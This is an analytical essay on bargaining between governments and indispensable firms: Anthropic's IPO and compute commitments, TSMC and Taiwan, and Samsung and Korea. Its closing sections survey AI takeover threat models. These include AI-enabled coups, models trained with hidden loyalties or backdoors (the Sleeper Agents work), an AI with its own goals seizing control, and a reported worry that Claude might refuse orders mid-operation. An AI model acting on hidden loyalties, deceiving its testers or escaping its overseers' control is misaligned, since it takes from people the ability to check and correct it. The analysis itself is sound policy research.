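Anthropic's public filing has since replaced the draft. An amendment of 10 November put purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total exceeds what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that about half of it falls due by 2030. The rest runs to 2045. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO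 Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that published totals mix obligations with different terms, and that the draft figure rests on a different reporting basis from later ones. The rise of almost $400 billion in six weeks therefore does not show that Anthropic signed that much in new contracts.

A contract that Anthropic can't cancel weakens it in a dispute just as spent money would. If a government order stopped the company from using $10 billion of computing and it could cancel the contract, it would be $10 billion better off without a settlement, and a settlement that split the gains equally would leave it $5 billion better off. If it has to pay regardless, it bears the whole cost. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and some might do so just because they feared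 the next order.

Anthropic has to commit money long before it knows what the government will let it sell. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it uses it, and that its agreements for Google's chips include five-year equipment leases. Anthropic also had no operating profit to absorb a shock in the third quarter of 2026, when it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

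The theory predicts that a firm in this position would hesitate to commit, and one group of contracts fits the prediction. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic signed its deals with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, between May and October 2026, after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic in March. The xAI deals in the draft prospectus are the ones Anthropic could largely cancel at 90 days' notice. But either side may have wanted that flexibility for ordinary commercial reasons. Most of Anthropic's other commitments are long and firm, so either it expected the government's terms to remain tolerable, or it thought that falling behind its rivals was the greater danger. Its explanation to investors was that computing power is becoming the main limit on AI development.

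### The November share sale

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the price of its first public share sale, 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic sold about 956 million of them, worth $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest. A separate private sale of non-voting shares to business partners, including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, was to raise another $26 billion.

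Together these sums would cover about eighteen months of commitments at the coming year's rate, even if Anthropic earned nothing. In Muthoo's terms, the company now has a strike fund, which lets it wait longer in a dispute. The real cushion is smaller, because Anthropic also has salaries and other bills to pay and does not plan to keep the money for that purpose. Still, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the first day of trading Amodei promised not to bend to "either business or political pressure" and said the stronger finances add to the company's resolve.

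The sale also gives more people a reason to object if the government harms the company, much as Kennecott's contracts did. An opinion article in Common Dreams, published before the sale, warned that once pension and index funds held the shares for tens of millions of households, investors would fight any proposal to slow AI development. It called for Congress to require a licence for such share sales, with a power to halt training that no computing contract could override. The article described the shareholders as an obstacle to regulation, but they might also defend Anthropic against a punishment unrelated to safety.

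Anthropic's suppliers are less dependable allies than Kennecott's. Anthropic must pay Google whether or not it can use the chips, so Google would lose little unless Anthropic went bankrupt. Google also sells a rival model, Gemini, and could probably rent the spare capacity to someone else while chips remain scarce. Anthropic has warned investors that the interests of Google, Amazon and Microsoft may not match its own. Some of its other partners borrow to buy chips, and The Business Times reports that Anthropic also warned that capacity could arrive late or cost more if their lenders became nervous. A government could therefore hurt Anthropic by making lenders doubt its future, without touching its contracts.

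Anthropic shareholders who wanted to settle with the government couldn't force the founders to do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that a single special share gives its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. But investors can still sell their shares, and a company that has promised to spend $900.9 billion will probably need to raise money from them again.

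## The view that an indispensable firm and its government bind each other: TSMC and Samsung

Taiwan's economy relies so heavily on the chipmaker TSMC, and South Korea's on Samsung, that neither country can walk away from its company. Anthropic's shareholders, by comparison, can sell their shares if the government's treatment of the company worries them. According to the fourth view of who holds the power, a government that depends on a company this much protects it and helps pay for its growth, but also denies it freedoms that other companies have, such as choosing where to build its newest factory. Neither side could find an equal replacement for the other, so both have poor alternatives to the relationship.

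In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson set out the general principle that one side's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. That dependence grows with how much the dependent side wants what the other supplies, and shrinks as alternatives appear. Two sides can therefore depend on each other heavily but unequally, and in Nash's formula only the inequality changes the terms. Heavy dependence on both sides makes a complete break unlikely, but still leaves them much to dispute.

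The political scientist David Kang found this pattern in South Korea under its military rulers. In *Crony Capitalism* (2002) he called the government and the chaebol, the big family-owned business groups, "mutual hostages". Ministers controlled the banks and could bankrupt any group, but they needed the groups' exports and political donations. Neither side could exploit the other too much, which in Kang's account kept corruption low enough for the economy to grow. President Chun Doo-hwan needed the chaebol as a whole, but he could manage without Kukje, the seventh-largest. In 1985 the banks cut off credit to Kukje, whose chairman had reportedly given too little to Chun's favoured causes, and the group fell apart.

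### How Taiwan and TSMC came to depend on each other

TSMC began as a government project. In 1985 ministers recruited Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run a state research institute, and they soon asked him to start a chip company. When TSMC opened in 1987, a government fund held about 48 percent of it and the Dutch electronics company Philips about 28 percent. Officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to supply the rest. The institute provided engineers, a factory and a manufacturing process developed from technology that Taiwan had licensed from the American company RCA in the 1970s. The state has since sold most of its shares, but it still owns about 6 percent and has a seat on the board. That seat used to be held by Kung Ming-hsin, now the economy minister, whose ministry approves TSMC's foreign investments.

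TSMC now makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. WTOP News' *US and Taiwan sign $250B trade deal, cutting tariffs on Taiwanese goods* (2026) reported that its market value was about $1.4 trillion in January 2026, the highest of any listed company in Asia. That is more than Taiwan's economy produces in a year. Integrated circuits made up about 35 percent of Taiwan's exports in 2024. S&P Global estimated that TSMC used about 8 percent of the island's electricity in 2023 and could use nearly a quarter by 2030.

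Taiwan's government has gone to some lengths to look after TSMC. During the 2021 drought, officials shut off irrigation to about a fifth of the island's irrigated farmland and compensated the farmers, while asking chipmakers for much smaller savings. But the government does not give TSMC everything it wants. In October 2024 it raised electricity prices for industry by an average of 12.5 percent and left household prices alone, although TSMC's finance chief complained that the company's power would now cost more in Taiwan than anywhere else it operated.

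TSMC would find it very hard to leave Taiwan. It has 19 advanced factories and packaging plants there and is working on 13 more (The Tribune, *Taiwan clears USD 44 billion in TSMC investments for United States expansion*, 2026). Its chairman, C.C. Wei, says a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a factory and another one or two to reach mass production (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan*, 2026). Replacing its Taiwanese plants abroad would take far longer than any dispute with ministers is likely to last.

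### Whether the factories protect the island

Many Taiwanese think that TSMC provides security as well as income. The journalist Craig Addison called the chip industry a "silicon shield" in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, and President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The argument is that China would hesitate to invade because its own industry needs Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output.

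The absence of an invasion is weak evidence for the silicon shield, since American warships and the difficulty of crossing the strait could explain it equally well. China's claim to Taiwan is also far older than TSMC, and a government willing to accept the other losses a war would bring might accept the loss of the chips too. China could not expect to capture a working factory either. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. *Broken Nest* (2021), by the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China attacked, which suggests they did not think the plants were enough of a deterrent already.

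American export controls may also be weakening the shield, because China loses less from a war that destroys TSMC if TSMC already refuses to make China's best chips. On 19 November 2026 new US rules removed a procedure that had let some Chinese chip designers use advanced factories without individual licences. TSMC then told affected customers that it would halt orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtained US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Most leading AI chips need processes of 7 nanometres or smaller, so the halt would cover them.

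The bargain between TSMC and Taipei depends more on whether officials believe in the silicon shield than on whether it works. If they believe in it, they will see every factory that opens in Arizona as a loss of some safety as well as jobs, and they will offer more to keep the next one in Taiwan.

### The rule that the newest process stays in Taiwan

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan at the end of 2025 and plans to start production on its 1.4-nanometre process, A14, in 2028. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, Taiwanese lawmakers worried that he would make TSMC produce 2-nanometre chips in Arizona ahead of schedule. Taipei Times (2024) reported that J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, told them TSMC could not do so because Taiwanese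 law kept overseas plants at least one generation behind.

The law was less definite than Kuo suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* (2025) notes that Taiwan's regulations had not explicitly set such a limit on chip processes. In April 2025 the legislature amended Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which had required approval only for overseas investments above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million). According to Taipei Times (2025), the amended article also covers investments in certain countries, industries or technologies that might harm national security or economic development. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that the one-generation limit, known as N-1, would apply to TSMC's American plants.

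Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister for science and technology, has since described a stricter limit, N-2, telling lawmakers that only processes two generations behind the best at home may go abroad, according to Taiwan News. He gave the example of TSMC making 1.6-nanometre chips overseas while making 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan, but 1.6 is two generations behind 1.2 and only one behind 1.4. How to count generations is also debatable, because TSMC planned to run two leading processes side by side from late 2026.

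Article 22 also had no start date when it passed. The official English text from the Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) leaves the date to the cabinet, and a law guide, Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), still described it as something the cabinet would set separately. Tom's Hardware gives the maximum fine for failing to correct a violation as NT$10 million (about $308,000), roughly a millionth of what TSMC has promised to invest in the United States. The government's stronger penalty is to revoke its approval of the investment.

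So far the ministry has mostly approved what TSMC wanted. In February 2026 Wei told Japan's prime minister that the company's second factory there would use a 3-nanometre process instead of the older ones first planned. The ministry agreed on 31 March (Tseng and Shih 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). That factory should start production in 2028 and the 3-nanometre plant in Arizona in 2027, both well after Taiwan's first 2-nanometre chips. TSMC would probably keep its newest process near its research staff even without a rule. The rule may be most useful to TSMC when Washington asks for more, since the company can answer that its own government will not allow it.

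### Washington as a third party

TSMC earned about 70 percent of its revenue from customers in North America in 2024, so the United States can hurt it badly. The company announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in 2020, under the first Trump administration. By 2024 the plan had grown to $65 billion, with $6.6 billion in grants from the Biden administration. Trump's second administration relied more on threats, and TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in American industry and that its government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States cut its tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. Hunnicutt reports in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal* that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United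 States. Lutnick also said that companies that did not build there would probably face a 100 percent tariff.

Nash's model can illustrate how this affects the bargain at home. Suppose TSMC and Taiwan share 100 from keeping every factory on the island, with 55 going to TSMC and 45 to Taiwan. Washington threatens a tariff that would cut the total to 70. Building some plants in America would avoid the tariff and cut the total only to 85. TSMC needs Taipei's approval to build abroad, so if the two can't agree, the tariff takes effect. Agreement leaves them 15 more to share than the tariff does, and each side gets half of the gain.

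| What the tariff would cost | TSMC under the tariff | Taiwan under the tariff | TSMC if they agree | Taiwan if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 20, Taiwan 10 | 35 | 35 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| TSMC 10, Taiwan 20 | 45 | 25 | 52.5 | 32.5 |

TSMC and Taiwan lose a combined 15 in both cases, and Washington decides who bears most of that loss by choosing what to tax. A tariff on chips would fall mainly on TSMC. A tariff on everything Taiwan sells would also hurt exporters of machinery and fruit. Their owners and workers vote in Taiwan, so this tariff would push Taipei to let TSMC build abroad. The loss in the model may be too large, because TSMC says it invests according to market conditions and customers' needs, and some of the Arizona plants might have made business sense without any threat.

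The January deal rewards continued construction. The Decoder reports that a Taiwanese company building an American factory can import 2.5 times the factory's planned output free of tariffs, and 1.5 times its actual output once it is running. A plant designed for 10,000 wafers a month, for example, would allow 25,000 tariff-free wafers during construction and 15,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance, the company has to start another plant. The incentive disappears only when American output is large enough for the smaller allowance to cover everything the company makes abroad. If 40 percent of TSMC's capacity were in the United States, which Lutnick named as his aim, its allowance would be 1.5 × 40 = 60, which covers the 60 percent still abroad.

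TSMC promised another $100 billion in July, bringing its total to $265 billion and 12 American facilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited the announcement to the January deal. On the day of the announcement, Taiwan's cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Trump was due in Arizona on 4 December for the groundbreaking of the fifth phase. The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) noted that he presents the investment as a result of his tariffs, although construction began under Biden.

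The tariffs are still unsettled. Since the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs, the administration has been rebuilding them under a different trade law. On 25 November it proposed to keep Taiwan's rate at no more than 15 percent, the lowest level among the 14 economies it was investigating. But People News' *美301產能過剩調查台灣列最低級別* (2026) reports that it also proposed an alternative rate of 25 percent on all Taiwanese goods in case it is dissatisfied with how Taiwan keeps its promises. Washington has not yet announced its chip tariff. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, says the January agreement already guarantees a zero rate within the quota and at most 15 percent outside it, according to NOWnews' *台灣列美301最低15%！蝴蝶蘭、鳳梨酥保豁免 鄭麗君拚定案* (2026). Taiwan's cabinet will send the agreements to the opposition-controlled legislature only after the tariff process ends, probably in early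 2027.

Taipei still has some control over TSMC's expansion because it approves the money in stages. By late September the economy ministry had cleared $44 billion of the $265 billion. It could refuse later instalments, though profits and loans raised in America might cover part of the gap. Taipei keeps its leverage over the money TSMC hasn't yet sent abroad, whereas Vernon's mining companies lost theirs once they had spent their money. Using that leverage would risk the 25 percent tariff, so the ministry's power over TSMC is weaker than its formal authority suggests. Officials have even had to reassure Washington that the restrictions target China, not the United States, according to Digitimes' *Taiwan reassures on advanced chip review rules*.

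American law also governs what TSMC does in its Taiwanese factories, as its Chinese customers learned in November. Taiwan had not made it a crime to export AI chips to China without authorisation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*, Kung said in October that the government planned to do so and to bring its rules closer to the American ones, which TSMC already had to obey.

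### Samsung's chairman and three Korean presidents

South Korea's experience with Samsung is better evidence on whether a state can punish a company it can't do without. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and Samsung Electronics is one of the country's two big chipmakers. Unlike TSMC, Samsung was always a private family business, though governments from the 1960s onwards steered cheap loans to it and other chaebol.

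In August 2017 a Seoul court sentenced Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's effective leader and its founder's grandson, to five years in prison. It found that he had bribed a confidante of President Park Geun-hye to win government support for his succession. An appeals court suspended his sentence in February 2018, freeing him after almost a year in jail. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, and in January 2021 he returned to prison with a sentence of two and a half years.

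President Moon Jae-in had promised to be tough on the chaebol, but in August 2021 his government released Lee on parole. The justice minister cited the state of the economy during the pandemic, and Moon's office said many people hoped Lee would help the country with chips and vaccines. Eleven days after his release, Samsung announced a three-year investment plan worth 240 trillion won (about $205 billion). In August 2022 Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, pardoned Lee, which lifted a ban on his working at the company. Yoon's justice ministry said the country needed business leaders who would overcome the economic crisis by investing and creating jobs. Polls showed that most Koreans approved. Both decisions fit Lindblom's argument that governments accommodate business because they need its investment, even when no firm threatens them.

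Lee's acquittal had little to do with clemency. Prosecutors charged him in 2020 with manipulating share prices and accounts to push through a 2015 merger that strengthened his control of the group. A trial court cleared him in February 2024, an appeals court agreed a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in July 2025. The judges found the prosecutors' evidence inadequate and excluded some of it because investigators had collected it improperly.

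Samsung doesn't appear to have needed Lee as much as ministers suggested. Samsung Electronics made a record profit in 2017, though Lee spent most of that year in jail. A government that depends on a company can still punish the person who runs it, which does less damage than punishing the company. But the record profit came from factories planned years earlier, so officials may still have been right to fear that nobody else in the group would approve very large new investments.

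### What prosecutions changed, and what laws changed

The record of other chaebol leaders suggests that convictions followed by pardons deter very little. Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, was convicted of bribery in 1996 and tax evasion in 2008. He was pardoned both times, the second time so that he could help South Korea's bid for the Winter Olympics. Chey Tae-won, who leads the SK group, was convicted of accounting fraud in 2003 and pardoned in 2008, then imprisoned for embezzlement in 2013 and pardoned again in 2015. In *Too Big to Jail?* (2016), Hansoo Choi and colleagues found that Korean judges were more likely to suspend the sentences of chaebol executives than those of other convicted executives.

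Some of Samsung's conduct changed after 2017. It closed the central strategy office through which the family had run the group, and in 2020 Lee apologised for the company's long hostility to trade unions and said he would not pass control to his children. He had an obvious reason to make promises, because he was awaiting his retrial and the judge had suggested that the company set up a better system for preventing crime. The judge later decided that the new compliance committee was not effective enough and jailed him. Still, Samsung signed its first collective agreement with its unions in 2021, and in July 2024 its workers went on strike for the first time.

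New laws and regulators probably changed more than the trials did. The large groups had long controlled many businesses with little money through loops of shareholdings, in which one company holds shares in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. The competition regulator counted 282 such loops in 2017 and 41 a year later, after President Moon's new government pressed the groups to unwind them. In July 2025 parliament made company directors legally responsible to all shareholders, over the objections of business groups.

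Successive governments have also been firmer with Samsung over taxes than over prison sentences. After Lee Kun-hee died in 2020, his family owed more than 12 trillion won (about $11 billion) in inheritance tax, one of the largest such bills in the world, payable in six instalments to April 2026. No government waived it. In 2025 parliament raised corporate tax by one percentage point from 2026. The difference fits Przeworski and Wallerstein's reasoning, because an inheritance tax takes money from the family rather than from Samsung's investment in new factories.

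The South Korean government conceded more on investment. It raised the tax credit for large companies' chip plants from 8 to 15 percent in 2023 and to 20 percent in 2025. Samsung and its rivals also wanted their researchers exempt from the 52-hour limit on the working week. Unions objected, and the chip support law that parliament passed in January 2026 left the exemption out. A law that took effect in March 2026 made it harder for employers to sue strikers for damages. Samsung is too important for ministers to want it to fail, but it regularly loses in parliament when voters oppose it.

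Washington has power over Samsung too. In 2025 it replaced Samsung's open-ended permission to send American equipment to its factories in China with licences that need renewing every year. South Korea faces the same alternative 25 percent tariff as Taiwan. Like TSMC, Samsung reportedly suspended some shipments to Chinese customers in November 2026.

### How far frontier AI firms are like chipmakers

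| | TSMC | Samsung | American frontier AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic substitutes | None at the newest processes | SK Hynix in memory chips, none in making other companies' most advanced chips | Three or four others |
| Vital asset | Factories and staff | Factories and staff | Model weights, staff and computing power, much of it rented |
| Ease of copying | Years, with the staff's help | Years, with the staff's help | Hours for the weights, longer for the skill to make the next model |
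| State's part in creating it | 48 percent of the shares and much of the technology | Cheap loans | No founding stake |
| Main customers | Foreign, mostly American | Mostly foreign | Mostly American at Anthropic |

The number of substitutes matters most. Taiwan's only other large contract chipmaker, UMC, gave up trying to match TSMC's newest processes in 2018, so an order that stopped TSMC would leave Taiwan with nothing comparable. Washington can turn from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google, as David Sacks argued when he ruled out a bailout, so Washington's position with any one lab is closer to Chun's with Kukje. France has only Mistral, so its position is closer to Taiwan's, though it could buy a substitute abroad.

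Taiwan can watch TSMC build a factory abroad for years before it produces anything, and can refuse to approve the next instalment of money. A lab could send its weights abroad in an afternoon, so the American government would have to forbid the transfer beforehand and catch anyone who disobeyed. A lab's weights also do much less to tie it to the United States than TSMC's domestic factories do to tie it to Taiwan.

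How easily a company's technology can be copied affects whether a government is tempted to seize the company. A chip factory would soon stop without its engineers and suppliers, as Liu warned about an invasion, so neither China nor Taiwan's own government would gain much by taking one. TSMC is confident enough of this to insist on running any plant that uses its methods. When Elon Musk discussed a joint chip factory called Terafab, Wei said that it "has got to be run by TSMC". A government that seized an AI lab's weights would have a working model the same day, and even if the model soon fell behind, a few months might be long enough in a war. Governments therefore have less reason to hold back from seizing an AI firm because they expect to gain nothing.

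A founding stake gave Taipei a board seat and early knowledge of TSMC's plans. American officials have neither with the labs, but they could still acquire a stake, as they did in August 2025 when they turned grants to the chipmaker Intel into about a tenth of its shares. Samsung's history shows the danger of such stakes. South Korea's National Pension Service, a state fund, held shares in one of the two companies in the 2015 merger and voted in favour of it. Because the state owned the deciding votes, Lee had more reason to seek favours from the president. The courts later jailed a former health minister for pressing the fund to support the merger.

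The comparison fails for the American labs because they don't depend on foreign customers as TSMC and Samsung do. Taipei bargains with TSMC while a stronger government threatens them both, and Seoul is in much the same position with Samsung. No foreign government can threaten Washington that way, and the labs' largest market is at home. Anthropic can't refuse American officials by citing another government's ban, as TSMC can by citing Taiwan's rule. The British and French governments have Taipei's problem. If London and Washington made conflicting demands of Google DeepMind, the company would have to weigh what each could do to it, and most of Google's money, chips and managers are in the United States.

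## The view that one firm's decisive lead would end the bargaining

A firm with a decisive lead, large enough to overpower a state, might not have to weigh governments' demands as Google DeepMind does. In the first example of Nash's model, the deal was worth 100, the government's fallback was 20 and the firm's was 30. If the firm could instead get 80 on its own, the deal would add nothing and the firm would have no reason to sign. Likewise, a government that could get 70 by taking over the lab would have no reason to sign.

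Writers who take this possibility seriously disagree about who would end up in control. Some expect the state to step in before any firm gains such a lead. Others worry that a firm's leaders could take over the state, either alone or together with the state's own leaders. Still others expect foreign governments to intervene first.

### Why a government might take control first

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on where AI was heading. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would not let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

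Aschenbrenner's argument has three premises. First, superintelligence would make existing weapons obsolete, so a lead of a few months could decide a war. Second, no private company could keep such a system from Chinese spies, because protecting it would require intelligence agencies, vetted staff and physical guards. Third, no sensible country would let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command its most powerful weapon. He thinks an executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

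He imagines contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, or a joint venture in which the labs agree to merge, more or less voluntarily. He does not expect soldiers to occupy the labs. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and electricity. Companies could later sell civilian versions, as Boeing did with the 707 after building bombers for the air force. He notes that this would still leave private firms with a larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where they make components but may never possess a finished bomb.

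The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside the essays. He therefore had a financial stake in the belief that very powerful AI was close, though not obviously in a government takeover of the labs.

The argument depends heavily on timing. Aschenbrenner compares Washington's likely response to the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed Covid for weeks, then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. But anyone could count Covid patients, whereas a breakthrough inside a lab may be invisible from outside. The government could miss the few months he considers most important. He admits that a last-minute intervention would be chaotic and might come after spies had stolen everything. He also doubts the government's competence. In the early years of atomic research, the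 physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 from the government, and an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

So far Washington has taken some control without taking over the labs. Its say over who may use the newest models gives it part of the chain of command that Aschenbrenner wanted. It has not merged any labs, and it blocked a release without spending trillions. If officials can get most of what they want this way, they may never see a reason to start the project he describes.

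In 2024, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill published the reply that matters most for the balance of power. They argued that merging the Western labs into one project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Competing labs at least limit what any one of them can do. Aschenbrenner's defence is that American courts, laws and customs have restrained the government for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He notes that the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to. They don't partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, but AI might remove that safeguard by replacing the people who would carry them out.

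### How a few people could use AI against the state

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, studied how a small group might use AI to seize power. They start from the fact that a coup needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet army and security service tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make such refusals irrelevant.

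1. AI replaces human staff. If AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials and obey whoever is at the top, a leader no longer needs to persuade thousands of people to follow an illegal order. AI could also replace employees inside a lab, who might otherwise refuse to help or warn the public.
2. The systems have hidden loyalties. Someone with access to training could make a model behave normally in every test but serve that person's interests when the moment came. If the model then helped to train its successors, the loyalty might pass to them, and other organisations might put them to use without knowing.
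3. A few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use the equivalent of a huge staff of experts to plan, break into computers or design weapons while everyone else had only an older model.

Experiments offer some support for the second mechanism. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But in a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. Those three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A government that buys AI for its armed forces would therefore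 want access to the weights and training data, which is a much larger demand than a test before release.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he lists risks from authoritarian governments and then says that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He reasons that the companies own or control large data centres, train the best models, know the most about using them and sometimes reach hundreds of millions of people a day. He thinks a company could use its products to manipulate those users and that the way AI companies govern themselves needs much more scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an interviewer in February that he was uncomfortable with how much power had gathered in a few companies, "almost by accident". Amodei has no commercial reason to describe his own company as a danger, although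 the warning fits Anthropic's reputation as the cautious lab.

The hardest step is getting the AI into a position where it could do harm, because a firm cannot replace another organisation's soldiers with its own systems. The armed forces would first have to buy those systems and connect them to weapons. The government could buy from several suppliers, keep people in charge of the most dangerous systems and refuse any product it couldn't inspect. Davidson and colleagues recommend precautions of this kind. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic on the much milder grounds that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation.

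The plotters would also have to trust their AI, because they would have dismissed the people who could check it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters might seize the state and then lose control of it to the AI. This risk may deter careful people from trying, but it makes an attempt by careless people more dangerous.

### When the leaders of the firm and the state act together

Davidson and colleagues' mechanisms fit a president at least as well as a company's chief executive, since a president already commands the armed forces and lacks only people willing to obey every order. The most direct route to a coup may therefore be an alliance in which the head of government supplies legal authority and force, and the lab supplies AI systems that don't refuse orders. The two leaders would still bargain, but over how to divide what they took from voters, courts and rival firms. Nash's model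 leaves out these groups because it counts only the gains to the two bargaining parties.

There are already arrangements that no one has both a reason and a right to object to, such as the revenue-sharing deal that won Nvidia and AMD their export licences. Taking over a country and trading licences for money both depend on a private agreement that no judge or legislature has to approve, though a takeover is far more serious.

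Such an alliance would be unstable because each leader would have a reason to betray the other afterwards. The AI systems could be kept secretly loyal to the chief executive, and the president could have the chief executive arrested. In Russia, for example, the businessman Boris Berezovsky used his television interests to help Vladimir Putin win power in 1999 and 2000, and by the end of 2000 Berezovsky had fled abroad to escape Putin's prosecutors. An executive who knows this history should hesitate to help a president escape the courts, since the executive might later need those courts.

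Aschenbrenner's project and this alliance would put much the same people in charge of much the same systems, and would differ mainly in whether independent officials could say no. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He advises against repeating that secrecy and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. Those checks would work only if the people running the project told the Senate what the systems could do.

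### Sabotage by other states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers would try to stop any state from gaining sole control of superintelligence, because that state might be able to disable even their nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to the labs. They expect that Russia or China would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, beginning with spying and covert interference and moving up to cyberattacks or missiles aimed at data centres. If every major power knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also opposes a new Manhattan Project for AI, because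 rivals would notice one and might attack it.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They think that nuclear deterrence worked because everyone could recognise an attack, see it coming, know who had launched it and expect devastating retaliation, and that sabotage of an AI project has few of these features. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised related objections, as did the AI governance researcher David Abecassis. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

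| Objection | Who raised it | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack | Wildeford and Delaney | Fully automated AI research is a clear step, and vague warnings can also deter |
| A rival could hide its work or leave outsiders unsure what it had built | Wildeford and Delaney | The largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and lab security is poor |
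| A victim might not know who attacked | Wildeford and Delaney | Sabotage stops the project whoever did it |
| The final jump could take days or weeks, too little time to react | Abecassis | Most projections give months or years, and states could agree on earlier warning signs |
| Stopping voluntarily costs a state as much as sabotage would, so it may as well continue | Rehman and colleagues | Warnings could still push it towards safer methods, and protecting its sites would slow it down |

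Hendrycks and Khoja answer the third objection well, because a state that wants to prevent something doesn't need to punish anyone. Their answer to the fifth is weaker. If sabotage only delays a project, a government that expects to win may accept some damage and carry on. Wildeford and Delaney's best point is about the risk to the attacker. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the possibility of American dominance later to the risk of nuclear war now. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the scheme with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international ban on frontier development, which states would enforce by bombing illegal data centres if necessary. Both plans depend on outsiders being able to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

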